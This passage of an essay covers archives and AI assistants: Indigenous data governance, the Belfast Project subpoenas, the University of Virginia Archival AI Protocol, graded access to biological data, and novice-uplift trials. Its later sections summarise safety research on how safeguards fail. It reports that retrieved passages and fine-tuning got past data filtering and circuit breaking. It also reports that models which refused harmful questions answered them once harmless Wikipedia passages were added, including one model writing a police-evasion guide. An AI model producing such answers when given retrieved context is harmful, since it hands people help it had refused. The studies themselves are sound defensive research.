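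A community also has to know what an archive holds. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) lists findability with governance and engagement as the three elements that New Zealand research institutions need. Before indexing a collection, an archive could send each community a list of the relevant items and ask which the assistant may quote, which it may only list and which it should leave out.

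The town archive could manage this for one burial ground, but the operator of a web search assistant can hardly consult every community whose songs appear online. It can still preserve labels, remove material on request and name someone to handle disputes. Organisations that promote open knowledge have begun to give their own contributors similar advice. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026) introduces an Indigenous-led guide by Terri Janke's team, and Creative Commons and Local Contexts' *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (2026) is for museums, libraries and archives deciding what to put online.

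For tightly restricted material, an assistant on the open web should rely on a membership list that the community keeps, and treat everyone else as an outsider. Mukurtu first identified its users by the details they entered themselves at the Warumungu cultural centre, where a false claim would probably not have lasted long among neighbours. An online assistant should not copy this method, because it cannot check a stranger's claim to be a Warumungu elder.

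## The University of Virginia protocol: letting AI search donated collections but not train on them

Donors also set terms for the letters, recordings and other records they give an archive, usually in a deed of gift that transfers ownership. They may want some papers closed for a number of years, or open only to supervised readers. Most existing deeds predate generative AI and don't mention it, so archivists now have to decide how the terms apply to chatbots.

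People with sensitive papers can keep or burn them instead of donating them, so archives depend on being trusted. An archive should therefore promise only what it can deliver. In a case that didn't involve AI, Boston College promised more than it could deliver.

### Boston College and the Belfast Project

In 2001 Boston College began an oral history of the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland. Researchers recorded former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and of loyalist paramilitary groups, who talked about crimes the police could still arrest them for. The college kept the tapes in a secure room of its Burns Library, labeled with code letters. Only the librarian and the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, were supposed to have the key matching the letters to names.

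According to *In re* (Lynch, 2012), a federal appeals court ruling, Moloney's contract required the college to guarantee the interviewees' conditions "to the extent American law allows". The agreement the interviewees signed left those words out. It closed the tapes until the speaker's death and added that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". Before the project started, the librarian warned Moloney that the college might not be able to refuse a court order. In *Belfast Project aftermath*, a letter to Times Higher Education, Moloney blames the librarian, who he says later admitted that the college's lawyer had never checked the agreement. Moloney adds that nobody would have taken part if the agreement had included the missing words.

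In 2010 Moloney published a book based on the interviews of two men who had died. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, who was still alive, had given interviews and admitted to a part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. British authorities investigating her death asked the United States for help under a treaty, and in 2011 the college received subpoenas for the tapes.

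Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, a former IRA member who had conducted the republican interviews, argued that the First Amendment protected their research. Lynch disagreed. The Supreme Court had held in 1972 that a reporter's promise of confidentiality does not excuse the reporter from giving evidence in a criminal investigation, and she thought academics had no better claim. Moloney and McIntyre would have lost even if the missing warning had been included, though the interviewees would have known about the risk when they decided to talk.

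The college did better in its own later appeal. A trial judge had ordered it to hand over 85 interviews, but Torruella (2013), in *In re*, cut this to the 11 that contained information about McConville's death. An interviewee known as "Z" had given 42 interviews, of which two were relevant. In 2014 the college offered to return the tapes to interviewees who asked for them and to keep no copies (CBS News, *Boston College Offers To Return Belfast Tapes*, 2014).

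Prosecutors in Belfast used Z's two interviews to charge Ivor Bell with encouraging the murder. Despite the code letter, O'Hara (2019), in *R v Ivor Bell*, found overwhelming evidence that Z was Bell, partly because Z referred to himself as "Ivor", mentioned a brother called Billy and described being in prison with the republican leader Gerry Adams. But O'Hara refused to let the jury consider the tapes, because Bell had talked under a "false guarantee" to an interviewer with his own agenda, and might have felt free to lie or settle scores because he expected no consequences in his lifetime. The jury acquitted him the next day, after prosecutors offered no further evidence. In April 2024 judges ordered that McIntyre's own interviews be released to the police, according to ITV News' *Anthony McIntyre Boston College interviews on IRA activity to be handed over* (2024).

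An archive that indexes confidential interviews should expect similar demands. Boston College selected the interviews for the trial judge by searching the collection for terms the government supplied. A retriever that finds passages by meaning would make it much easier to comply with a subpoena for everything on a subject, and donors may want to know that before they agree to have their interviews indexed.

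### The Protocol's rule

The University of Virginia protocol, which one blogger applied to the Nazi Party membership cards, is an attempt to write promises about AI that an archive can keep. Leo S. Lo, who heads the university's libraries, published version 1.1 of *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (2026) in January. It covers material an archive owns, digitised or not, along with catalogues and descriptions. It does not cover papers on deposit, which the archive stores for someone else, or public domain materials with no donor, community or ethical restriction.

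Lo sums up the core rule as "No access without control." An archive should refuse to let anyone train an irreversible model on its material unless two conditions hold. The trainer must be able to show in practice which items the model's output comes from, and the archive must have an enforceable contractual right to stop further use. Lo groups the requirements under three headings:

- *Provenance.* An AI system that cannot cite the archival source of a statement should not make the statement from archival material. A citation has to identify the collection, the item and, where possible, the page.
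- *Obligation.* The archive keeps its promises to donors and communities, and declines a use when it is unsure what it owes them.
- *Control.* The archive can decide whether AI uses a collection, change its mind later, and see where the systems that depend on it are running.

By default these rules allow retrieval, because the documents stay with the archive and the assistant can cite them. They also allow a narrow model trained on one collection, if the archive can have the whole model destroyed. They rule out training a general-purpose commercial model.

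### A request for a doctor's papers

Suppose the town archive holds 2,000 letters that belonged to a Dr Hale, who treated the men who built the Mill Street bridge. His daughter donated them in 1996 under a deed that lets the archive use them for "any educational purpose" but keeps 400 letters from patients closed until 2045. A historian wants an AI to search all 2,000 for mentions of accidents, and plans to upload scans to a commercial chatbot. Lo's *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (2026) has six steps for handling such a request.

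1. *Intake.* The historian fills in a form about the letters, the tool, where it will run, what it will produce and how long she needs it. She ticks "retrieval-based", since the chatbot will only be searching.
2. *Classification.* The archivist checks this with five questions. Will the letters go to an outside server that the archive doesn't control? Do the vendor's terms mention training on uploads? Will the letters become part of a model that the archive can't delete? Will it be impossible to remove them afterwards? Could anyone pass on a model or dataset that contains them? One "yes" or "unknown" is enough to make this a training request, and the answer about the server is yes. The historian changes her plan to a model on the archive's own server, and all five answers become no.
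3. *Rights and ethics.* The archivist reads the deed. Lo warns against treating an old phrase like "any educational purpose" as permission to train, and recommends a legal review. The closure of the patients' letters is clear, so they stay out of the index. If the papers held Indigenous knowledge, the archivist might also have to wait for the community's answer.
4. *Decision path.* Retrieval requests take Path A. The archivist confirms that the archive can remove the letters and shut the system down, that answers link back to their sources, that the project serves research, and that restricted letters remain under the existing rules. On Path B, for training, the vendor would have had to satisfy the core rule, and the archive would normally have refused.
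5. *Conditions.* The archive forbids training and sharing, sets a date for deletion and reserves the right to stop the project. Its staff have catalogued the papers only by box and folder, so the assistant can cite a folder but not a letter. Under the toolkit that is good enough for approved research but not for a public assistant.
6. *Record.* The archivist logs the decision and sets a date to review it.

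If the archive refuses a proposal, it gives a reason and invites a revised one. The toolkit doesn't provide for an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, though the International Council on Archives recommends one when an archive denies access to records.

Parts of the toolkit are stricter than Lo probably intended. Many retrieval assistants send passages to a model on a vendor's server, under a contract that forbids training on them. The question about outside servers classifies all of these as training requests, although Path A allows a "trusted partner under contract". The toolkit also forbids "embedding at scale" by default, but the town archive built its index by embedding every passage. The intake form refers to embedding "into model weights", which is presumably what Lo meant. An archive that adopts the toolkit should correct the wording, or a cautious archivist could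 refuse the systems the Protocol recommends.

### Why training is harder to undo

A retriever searches for passages again for every question, so once the archive deletes a letter and its vectors from the index, later searches can't find the letter.

Training leaves no separate copy to delete. The developer feeds text to the model in batches and after each one slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

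w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t), d(t))

Here w(t) is the set of weights at step t, d(t) is the batch of text used at that step, L measures how badly the model predicts the text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If one of Hale's letters is in batch 5,000, every later adjustment starts from weights that the letter has already changed, so subtracting the letter's adjustment at the end would not produce the model that would have existed without it. The developer could retrain without the letter, but is unlikely to retrain a large model for one archive.

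Lo writes that it is usually impossible to isolate a document's influence on a trained model, remove it on demand or verify that it is gone. The Protocol therefore adopts conservators' principle of avoiding treatments that their successors can't undo.

Reversibility is separate from safety. If the archive indexed the patients' letters by mistake, the assistant could quote a man's name and injuries to the first visitor who asked, and deleting the letters the next day would not help him. Training a model on a century of routine council minutes can't be undone, but it would probably hurt nobody. Because indexing can still harm people, Path A needs the ordinary access rules, and Lo keeps them.

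### What is left after a deletion

Removing a document from a retrieval system can also leave copies and derived data behind. The toolkit's conditions include deletion from "backups, caches, and logs where feasible", which implies that deletion sometimes isn't feasible. The historian may also have made a table of every accident in Hale's letters, with names and dates. The archive can demand that she delete such derived data, but it will mostly have to rely on her word that she has done so.

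Lo's provenance requirements make deletion harder. To show where answers came from, an archive is supposed to log the question, the items retrieved and, if its rules permit, the answer. If a log entry quotes a letter, the quotation can remain after the archive deletes the letter. Lo tells archives to keep restricted content out of logs unless their policies allow it and access controls protect it.

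Readers' saved copies also survive a takedown, as happened with the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the toolkit, an archive can't stop a reader from uploading public scans to a chatbot. Companies also get some copies through contracts that nobody thought of as AI deals. In *Memory Without Origin* (2026), Lo warns that a company may digitise a collection cheaply and keep a set of scans with no limit on later use.

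The distinction between retrieval and training still matters, because an archivist can list the places where a copy may remain and check most of them, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But the advantage is large only for material the archive has not released. Once scans are on the open web, companies can copy them without permission, so refusing to license them for training stops only the companies that ask.

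This affects what archivists can promise donors. Under Lo's standard clause for new deeds, the archive will not "authorize" the training of general-purpose models that fail the core rule, and any archive can keep that promise. Lo's suggested reply to a worried donor goes further, saying "We will not let your material disappear into AI systems we cannot control." An archive that puts its scans online can't guarantee that. Boston College made a similar mistake when it promised more in its contract with interviewees than in its more careful contract with the project's director. Neither of Lo's model clauses for donors mentions court orders, so an archive that uses them should add a sentence that does.

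### The case against control

The Authors Alliance, an American group for authors who want their work widely read, attacked the Protocol in March 2026. Its *Library and Archives 101* accepts that archives sometimes have to restrict records, such as collections so sensitive that access could put living people in physical danger. It objects to restrictions based on the reader's technology rather than the material's sensitivity. Archivists don't demand the right to destroy a published biography if they later dislike how it used their papers.

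The essay also argues that the provenance test for training is in effect a ban, because no current model can pass it and perhaps none ever will. Researchers can estimate how much a training document contributed to a particular output, but the estimates are rough and nothing like a citation. The essay describes the Protocol's citation standard for retrieval as sensible and says it already gives readers a way to check an answer.

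Enforcement is the other problem. To exclude commercial users, an archive would have to monitor all its readers to identify them, and then pay for lawyers. Scholars would obey the rules, but less scrupulous users would ignore them. Libraries at the University of North Carolina have tried throttling, firewalls and browser checks against AI crawlers, which adapted at each stage. Negotiated agreements would also favour companies with legal departments over small research groups. An archive that hopes to sell access also has a reason to keep its collections off the web, where everyone could read them for free.

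Lo replied in April, without naming the Authors Alliance, that critics confuse access with stewardship. Access is about whether a reader may consult a letter, and the answer is normally yes. An archive needs a better reason to do something permanent with the letter, which is a question of stewardship. Lo agrees that present methods can't trace a model's output to particular training documents, and thinks archives should refuse training for that reason. A standard that today's models could meet, Lo argues, would permit irreversible decisions based on assurances nobody can verify. Lo also restates the core rule as "no access without accountability", which is softer wording but keeps the presumption against training.

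The two sides therefore agree on the technical facts and differ over who should bear the consequences. Lo has the better argument about Hale's closed letters, because the archive holds the only copies, made a specific promise, and can easily keep it by withholding them. The Authors Alliance has the better argument about records that are already open and harm nobody, because a ban hinders honest researchers and gives donors little. An archive could follow both arguments by deciding collection by collection, refusing training where living people, donors' conditions or community rules are involved and considering it elsewhere.

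### Archives that avoid AI and archives that run their own

The Rockefeller Archive Center in New York State is stricter than the Protocol about its own staff's use of AI, though in some ways more relaxed about other people's. Its *AI Use in Our Archival Processes* explains that its archivists don't use AI to select, describe, preserve or provide access to records. They object to how AI companies treat copyright and users' privacy, to the energy and water that AI consumes, and to software that imitates an archivist's judgement. They also never sell their holdings as training data. But the center helps readers who want to use AI themselves by offering open licences and bulk downloads where donor agreements and copyright law allow.

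Lo recommends using AI to draft descriptions of uncatalogued boxes, with an archivist checking each draft before release. An archive that doesn't use AI this way will take longer to open its backlog, but it also avoids putting a model's mistakes in its catalogue.

Other archives have built AI assistants for the public. The European Parliament's Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, uses the Parliament's historical records to answer questions and cites the documents. The National Library of Luxembourg also has an assistant, and the US National Archives has piloted one. An archive that runs its own assistant can choose what goes into the index and remove it later, as the Protocol calls for.

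Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, argue that AI assistants in archives can make the past look simpler and better documented than it is. Officials and families decide which records to keep, and some of those are later lost by chance. Archivists digitise only part of what survives. A retriever picks a handful of passages from that part, and the model turns them into a few confident paragraphs. At the European Parliament, an answer in 2024 could draw on at most ten documents, and only from the 75,000 checked files, about 5% of the roughly 1.5 million in total.

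The way archives advertise these tools makes this worse. The Parliament's website announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and a pilot version of the American assistant introduced itself as an "Expert Archivist". Finn and Khosrowi want archives to state how many documents an assistant searches and to separate finding records from interpreting them. They suggest calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They didn't test how readers respond to any of this, and they doubt that disclaimers do much for people who can't recognise an error. Still, archives could easily add a line giving the size of the index.

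Citations don't solve the problem, because they let a reader check only what the assistant found. Suppose the historian asks how dangerous the work on the Mill Street bridge was. Most of Hale's open letters are to and from the contractor, and the injured men's letters are closed. The assistant could cite every sentence correctly and still give her only the employer's version. It should add that 400 letters from patients exist and will open in 2045.

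## Records that could help an attacker: the RAND test and graded access to biological data

Closing Dr Hale's letters protects the patients who wrote them. Other records could help an attacker hurt people the records never mention. Whoever holds such records has to guess who might use them and how. US agencies made many such guesses after the attacks of 11 September 2001, often about documents they had already published.

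### A disc that libraries had to destroy

In October 2001 the US Geological Survey asked the Government Printing Office to have libraries destroy a CD-ROM about the surface waters that supply large American water systems. The office sends federal publications to "depository" libraries for the public to use. A week later it passed the request to the 335 libraries that had chosen the disc for their collections.

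The Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) explains that depository copies remain federal property and the official who sent the letter had no legal power to refuse the withdrawal request. The office had distributed 230,019 titles since fiscal 1995 and recalled only 20, usually because they contained errors or newer information had replaced them. As of mid-January 2002, the USGS CD-ROM was the only document it had recalled since the attacks.

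Butch Kinerney, a spokesman for the Survey, told reporters that the data had a thousand legitimate uses. "We just don't want to offer it up on a silver platter", he said, according to The Badger Herald (2002).

The agency that published the disc also made the decision to withdraw it, and gave only a very general reason and no end date. When someone from the library community questioned the order, the Survey replied that its own committee on sensitive information had confirmed it. Nobody independent reviewed the decision. Libraries could have locked the disc away instead of destroying it, so that officials could change their minds later and a water engineer could consult it in the meantime.

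Other agencies took maps and data off their websites or put them behind passwords. Officials then spent years trying to work out which of this material was sensitive, as *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) describes.

### RAND's three questions

The American research organisation RAND offered them a method in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency with the Geological Survey as a partner. The study covered geospatial information, which includes maps, aerial photographs, coordinates and written descriptions of places.

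The researchers imagined a series of attacks and considered what information each would require. Someone choosing a target needs to know what is there and roughly where, and many sources reveal that. Someone planning the attack itself needs current details of the site's layout and security, which are scarce in public sources. Attackers can also visit a site or change the plan to suit what they have learned, whereas a defender has to close off every source.

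Next the researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, in 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. They picked out 629 datasets that looked especially likely to be sensitive, and assessed them with the first two of these questions:

1. *Is it useful to an attacker, either for choosing a target or for planning?* Fewer than 6% of the datasets were, or at most 37.
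2. *Is it unique, or could the attacker easily get it elsewhere?* Fewer than 1% were both useful and unique, or at most six.
3. *What would society gain and lose if the agency withheld it?* RAND gives no share for this question, because nobody had thoroughly studied what public access to such information is worth.

RAND found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. Agencies had already withdrawn the few that were both useful and unique, or put them behind passwords.

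One case study shows why so few datasets got past the second question. A federal web page gave the location of an offshore platform near California, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map, so taking down the federal page would not have hidden the location. The third question matters because people who live or work near a chemical plant or a gas pipeline need to know where it is.

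The town archive could use the same questions. The location of the Mill Street bridge is on every map, so the assistant can give it to anyone. The engineer's drawing is useful to an attacker because it shows weaknesses that nobody can see from the road, and it is unique because the archive has the only copy. But the town's engineers need the drawing for repairs, and closing it to them would make the bridge less safe. The third question therefore gives the archive a reason to restrict the drawing rather than destroy it or close it completely.

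RAND's second question has a weakness that the researchers partly recognised. Some of the outside sources had copied their data from federal ones. If two institutions hold the same sensitive plan and each keeps it open because the other does, the plan stays public, even though they could have protected it by both restricting access. RAND also left out new sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. That was a reasonable way to keep a large project manageable in 2004, but retrieval assistants routinely combine sources.

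### Five levels for biological data

A biological dataset can be dangerous even if a human reader would learn nothing useful from it, because an AI model trained on it may learn to predict or design harmful viruses. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left some viral data out of training for this reason, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on data about viruses that infect humans, its predictions improved. Leaving data out of a model's training therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and add them back.

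In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed controlling the data themselves through five "biosecurity data levels" (*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). The three lead authors are Allison Berke of RAND, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University. An overlapping group put the case to a wider scientific audience in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*).

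Each level depends on what an AI system could learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
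| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users who prove their identity | Hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand | A secure environment with stricter identity checks |

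A secure research environment works much like a supervised reading room. Researchers send their programs to the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. If a researcher trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights stay inside too. Health researchers already use such environments to study patient records, for example through England's OpenSAFELY, but not for very large AI training runs.

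The proposal handles who decides and how to appeal better than the disc order did. An independent board of experts would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would review that classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadline and the right to appeal because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months, and scientists find their decisions difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal sets no fixed closure period, but the board would regularly revise the rules, and restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

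The rules would cover only new data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu said that legitimate researchers should be able to get such data, but that nobody should post them online where downloads can't be traced. Axios also reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls in general.

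### Doubts about the levels

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. The exception for outbreaks is meant to deal with this, but it has to take effect very quickly, because scientists most need to share data early on, when officials may not yet know that an outbreak is significant.

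It is also unclear how much data the levels should cover. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates 1%. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, calls it an open question whether controls can stop at data on human pathogens. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the best AI models train on all the data their developers can get, so wider controls would hold these models back more. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading access to the tools as well and checking who the users are.

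The definitions need work too. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules as too vague because they make scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated". But their own definitions use the same phrase, and they leave it to the board to turn the levels into objective rules. They also assume that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels protect. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will have to change.

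### A model that never read the dangerous documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering training data on ordinary language models. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

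Their filter had two steps. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then cleared the flagged documents it classified as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the program flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In a shorter final training stage, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 5.0%. The classifier cleared almost half of what the word list would have blocked, much as a librarian might unblock health pages that a web filter had caught.

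The researchers then tested the models on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. They first had to clean up the test, because a model could get 46% of the original four-choice questions right just by picking the longest answer. On one version of the cleaned test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

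It was also hard to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a large amount for a determined attacker, though good training material may be hard to find.

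Retrieval got around the filter easily. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They then asked the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could use facts in it that they had never learned.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when the model meets harmful material. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers combined further training with abstracts in the prompt, as did every other defence they tried. These results come from small models that could only answer test questions, so they are weak evidence of how well today's much larger assistants would resist.

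The result means that a developer cannot make up for a retrieval assistant's carelessly built index by filtering the training data. It also suggests a useful arrangement, proposed by O'Brien and colleagues, in which a company keeps dangerous knowledge out of its model and puts it in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while a stranger would get only what the model can answer without the database. The company could correct the database or withdraw someone's access at any time, which it can't do with knowledge stored in the weights. This works only while the company controls both the model and the search tool, because someone running a downloaded copy can connect it to any documents they like.

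In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model that can find harmful material with a search tool probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool.

### When the pieces are already public

That footnote is a version of RAND's second question. Its argument is strong for a single document, because withholding a page that anyone can find with one search burdens honest readers and barely slows an attacker. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from combining several documents.

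Suppose that a harmful plan depends on five facts in five different public documents, and that a novice with a search engine has an even chance of finding and understanding each one. The chance of getting all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If an assistant raises the chance to 90% for each fact, the chance of getting them all becomes

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The assistant makes a person less than twice as likely to get each fact, but about 19 times as likely to get all five. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the five searches as independent. It also covers only finding and understanding the facts, which is far from carrying out the plan. But an archivist who checked the documents one at a time would clear all five, because each is already on the open web. The librarians who helped Hauptman left him to put the information together himself.

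Withholding the five documents is seldom right, because each may have many good uses. In some experiments, models have produced harmful answers even from Wikipedia articles, which nobody could sensibly withhold. The archive can instead leave the documents open and limit what the assistant will assemble on a few dangerous subjects.

### How much AI adds to a search engine

Researchers can test whether assistants help novices this much by giving one group AI and another only the internet. Early trials found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a small, statistically insignificant advantage, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans were no more viable with AI than without it.

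Later models helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI models from mid-2025. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat higher than the ratio of these percentages.) Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

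AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of problems. For that set, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because nobody had to search for the right source. If they are correct, finding and choosing sources is a large part of what AI contributes, and a novice can fail to find the right source even when it is public. The evidence is weak, though, because some models refused to help with this set and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

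Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to complete a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. Only 5.2% of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, though the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out a small loss or a substantial gain. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

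Many people took this to mean that written advice can't replace hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks and found another cause, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 56 participants in the AI group seemed to have got the planning right, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan, which raises the success rate to 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

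Other recent work also casts doubt on whether laboratory work is a barrier to attackers. Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

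The footnote's reassurance therefore no longer holds for work on paper, and it is becoming less reliable for laboratory work. But none of these trials separates what the models retrieved from what they had learned in training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants could use both a web-search tool and models that answered without searching. These figures therefore don't show how much of the help an archive would prevent by restricting its index. If a model has already learned the dangerous facts, restricting the index achieves little, so the two controls in *Deep Ignorance* depend on each other.

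### Available compared with what?

AI developers now use a form of the availability argument when they decide whether to release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a model people could already use. Novices wrote a hypothetical plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, without knowing which model was helping them. Reflection used the results as one input in judging how much risk the release would add. It says the trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work.

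Comparing a new model with one already available is sensible for a single release, but if every developer does this, the standard loosens over time. Suppose each new model helps a novice 10% more than the last, and each developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten more releases, the newest model helps 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as much as the first, although nobody approved an increase of that size. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each model with a baseline that changes more slowly, such as a novice with a search engine and no AI.

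Archives could make the same mistake with documents. Before treating a plan as harmless because a commercial assistant can already reconstruct it, an archivist should check whether the assistant really can, and whether it used the archive's own website to do so.

RAND's second question, whether each document is available elsewhere, needs a small change for retrieval assistants. The archive should find out whether the person asking could get the same finished answer elsewhere with about the same effort. To do that, its staff have to test the assistant with questions that draw on the whole collection, since reviewing documents one at a time won't show what they reveal together. If a visitor asks where the Mill Street bridge would fail, the assistant should decline to work it out, even from open files. It can still say that the engineer's papers exist and that the drawing is restricted, and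 refer a repair engineer to the archivist who can check her identity and show her the drawing.

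## Experiments in which safe documents led to unsafe answers

An archive that tests its assistant this way may get dangerous answers that it can't trace to any document. A language model can refuse a harmful question when given no documents, then answer it when the software adds a few harmless passages on the same subject. Three researchers at Bloomberg published a large test of this effect in April 2025, and later studies have shown more precisely when it happens.

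### Eleven models, with and without Wikipedia

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* tested whether models are safer when they answer from a reputable source than when they answer from memory. It put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. The questions came from existing safety tests and covered 16 categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning.

Each model answered both from memory and with five passages from English Wikipedia, along with an instruction to use only those passages. A keyword-based retriever picked the passages from about 20 million. Another language model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

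Eight of the 11 models behaved very differently with the passages, and most gave many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from seven categories to all 16. The results were nearly the same when the instructions also let the models use their own knowledge.

Wikipedia itself was an obvious suspect, since an article about a famous computer virus could help someone write a new one. An, Zhang and Dredze had two models check the passages, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer to the question. Unsafe sets made unsafe answers much more likely, but most models also did worse with safe sets than with no documents at all. These are the shares of unsafe answers for six of the models:

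| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Gemma-7B looks like an exception mainly because it was bad at finding answers in the passages.

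The overall figure for Llama-3-8B is an average of its results with safe and unsafe sets, weighted by how common each was:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe document sets account for 81.8% of the unsafe answers before rounding. An unsafe set was about four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were 18 times as common. Replacing every unsafe set with a safe one would probably have lowered the rate of unsafe answers only to about 7.9%.

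### Where the harmful content came from

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after receiving safe passages and noticed two behaviours. Sometimes the model used information in the passages for a harmful purpose. One model, for example, was given an explanation of why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and used it to write a misleading speech. In other cases the model added harmful material from memory, although the researchers had told it to use only the passages.

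Without documents, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. The retriever then supplied passages on the history of police pursuits, the law on shooting at moving cars, a fugitive bank robber and the tactics of Spitfire pilots. With these passages in the prompt, the model wrote the guide. Most of its advice was not in the passages, but it took one point from them. The passages mentioned that police use GPS trackers to follow fleeing cars, and the model recommended the same trackers to the driver.

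That tip would be useless to a fugitive, and the guide also suggested surrendering. Llama Guard 2 classified answers by whether they broke a safety policy, which is a much lower standard than whether they would help someone do harm. The 9.2% is therefore not comparable with results from the trials that measured how much AI helps novices with biology.

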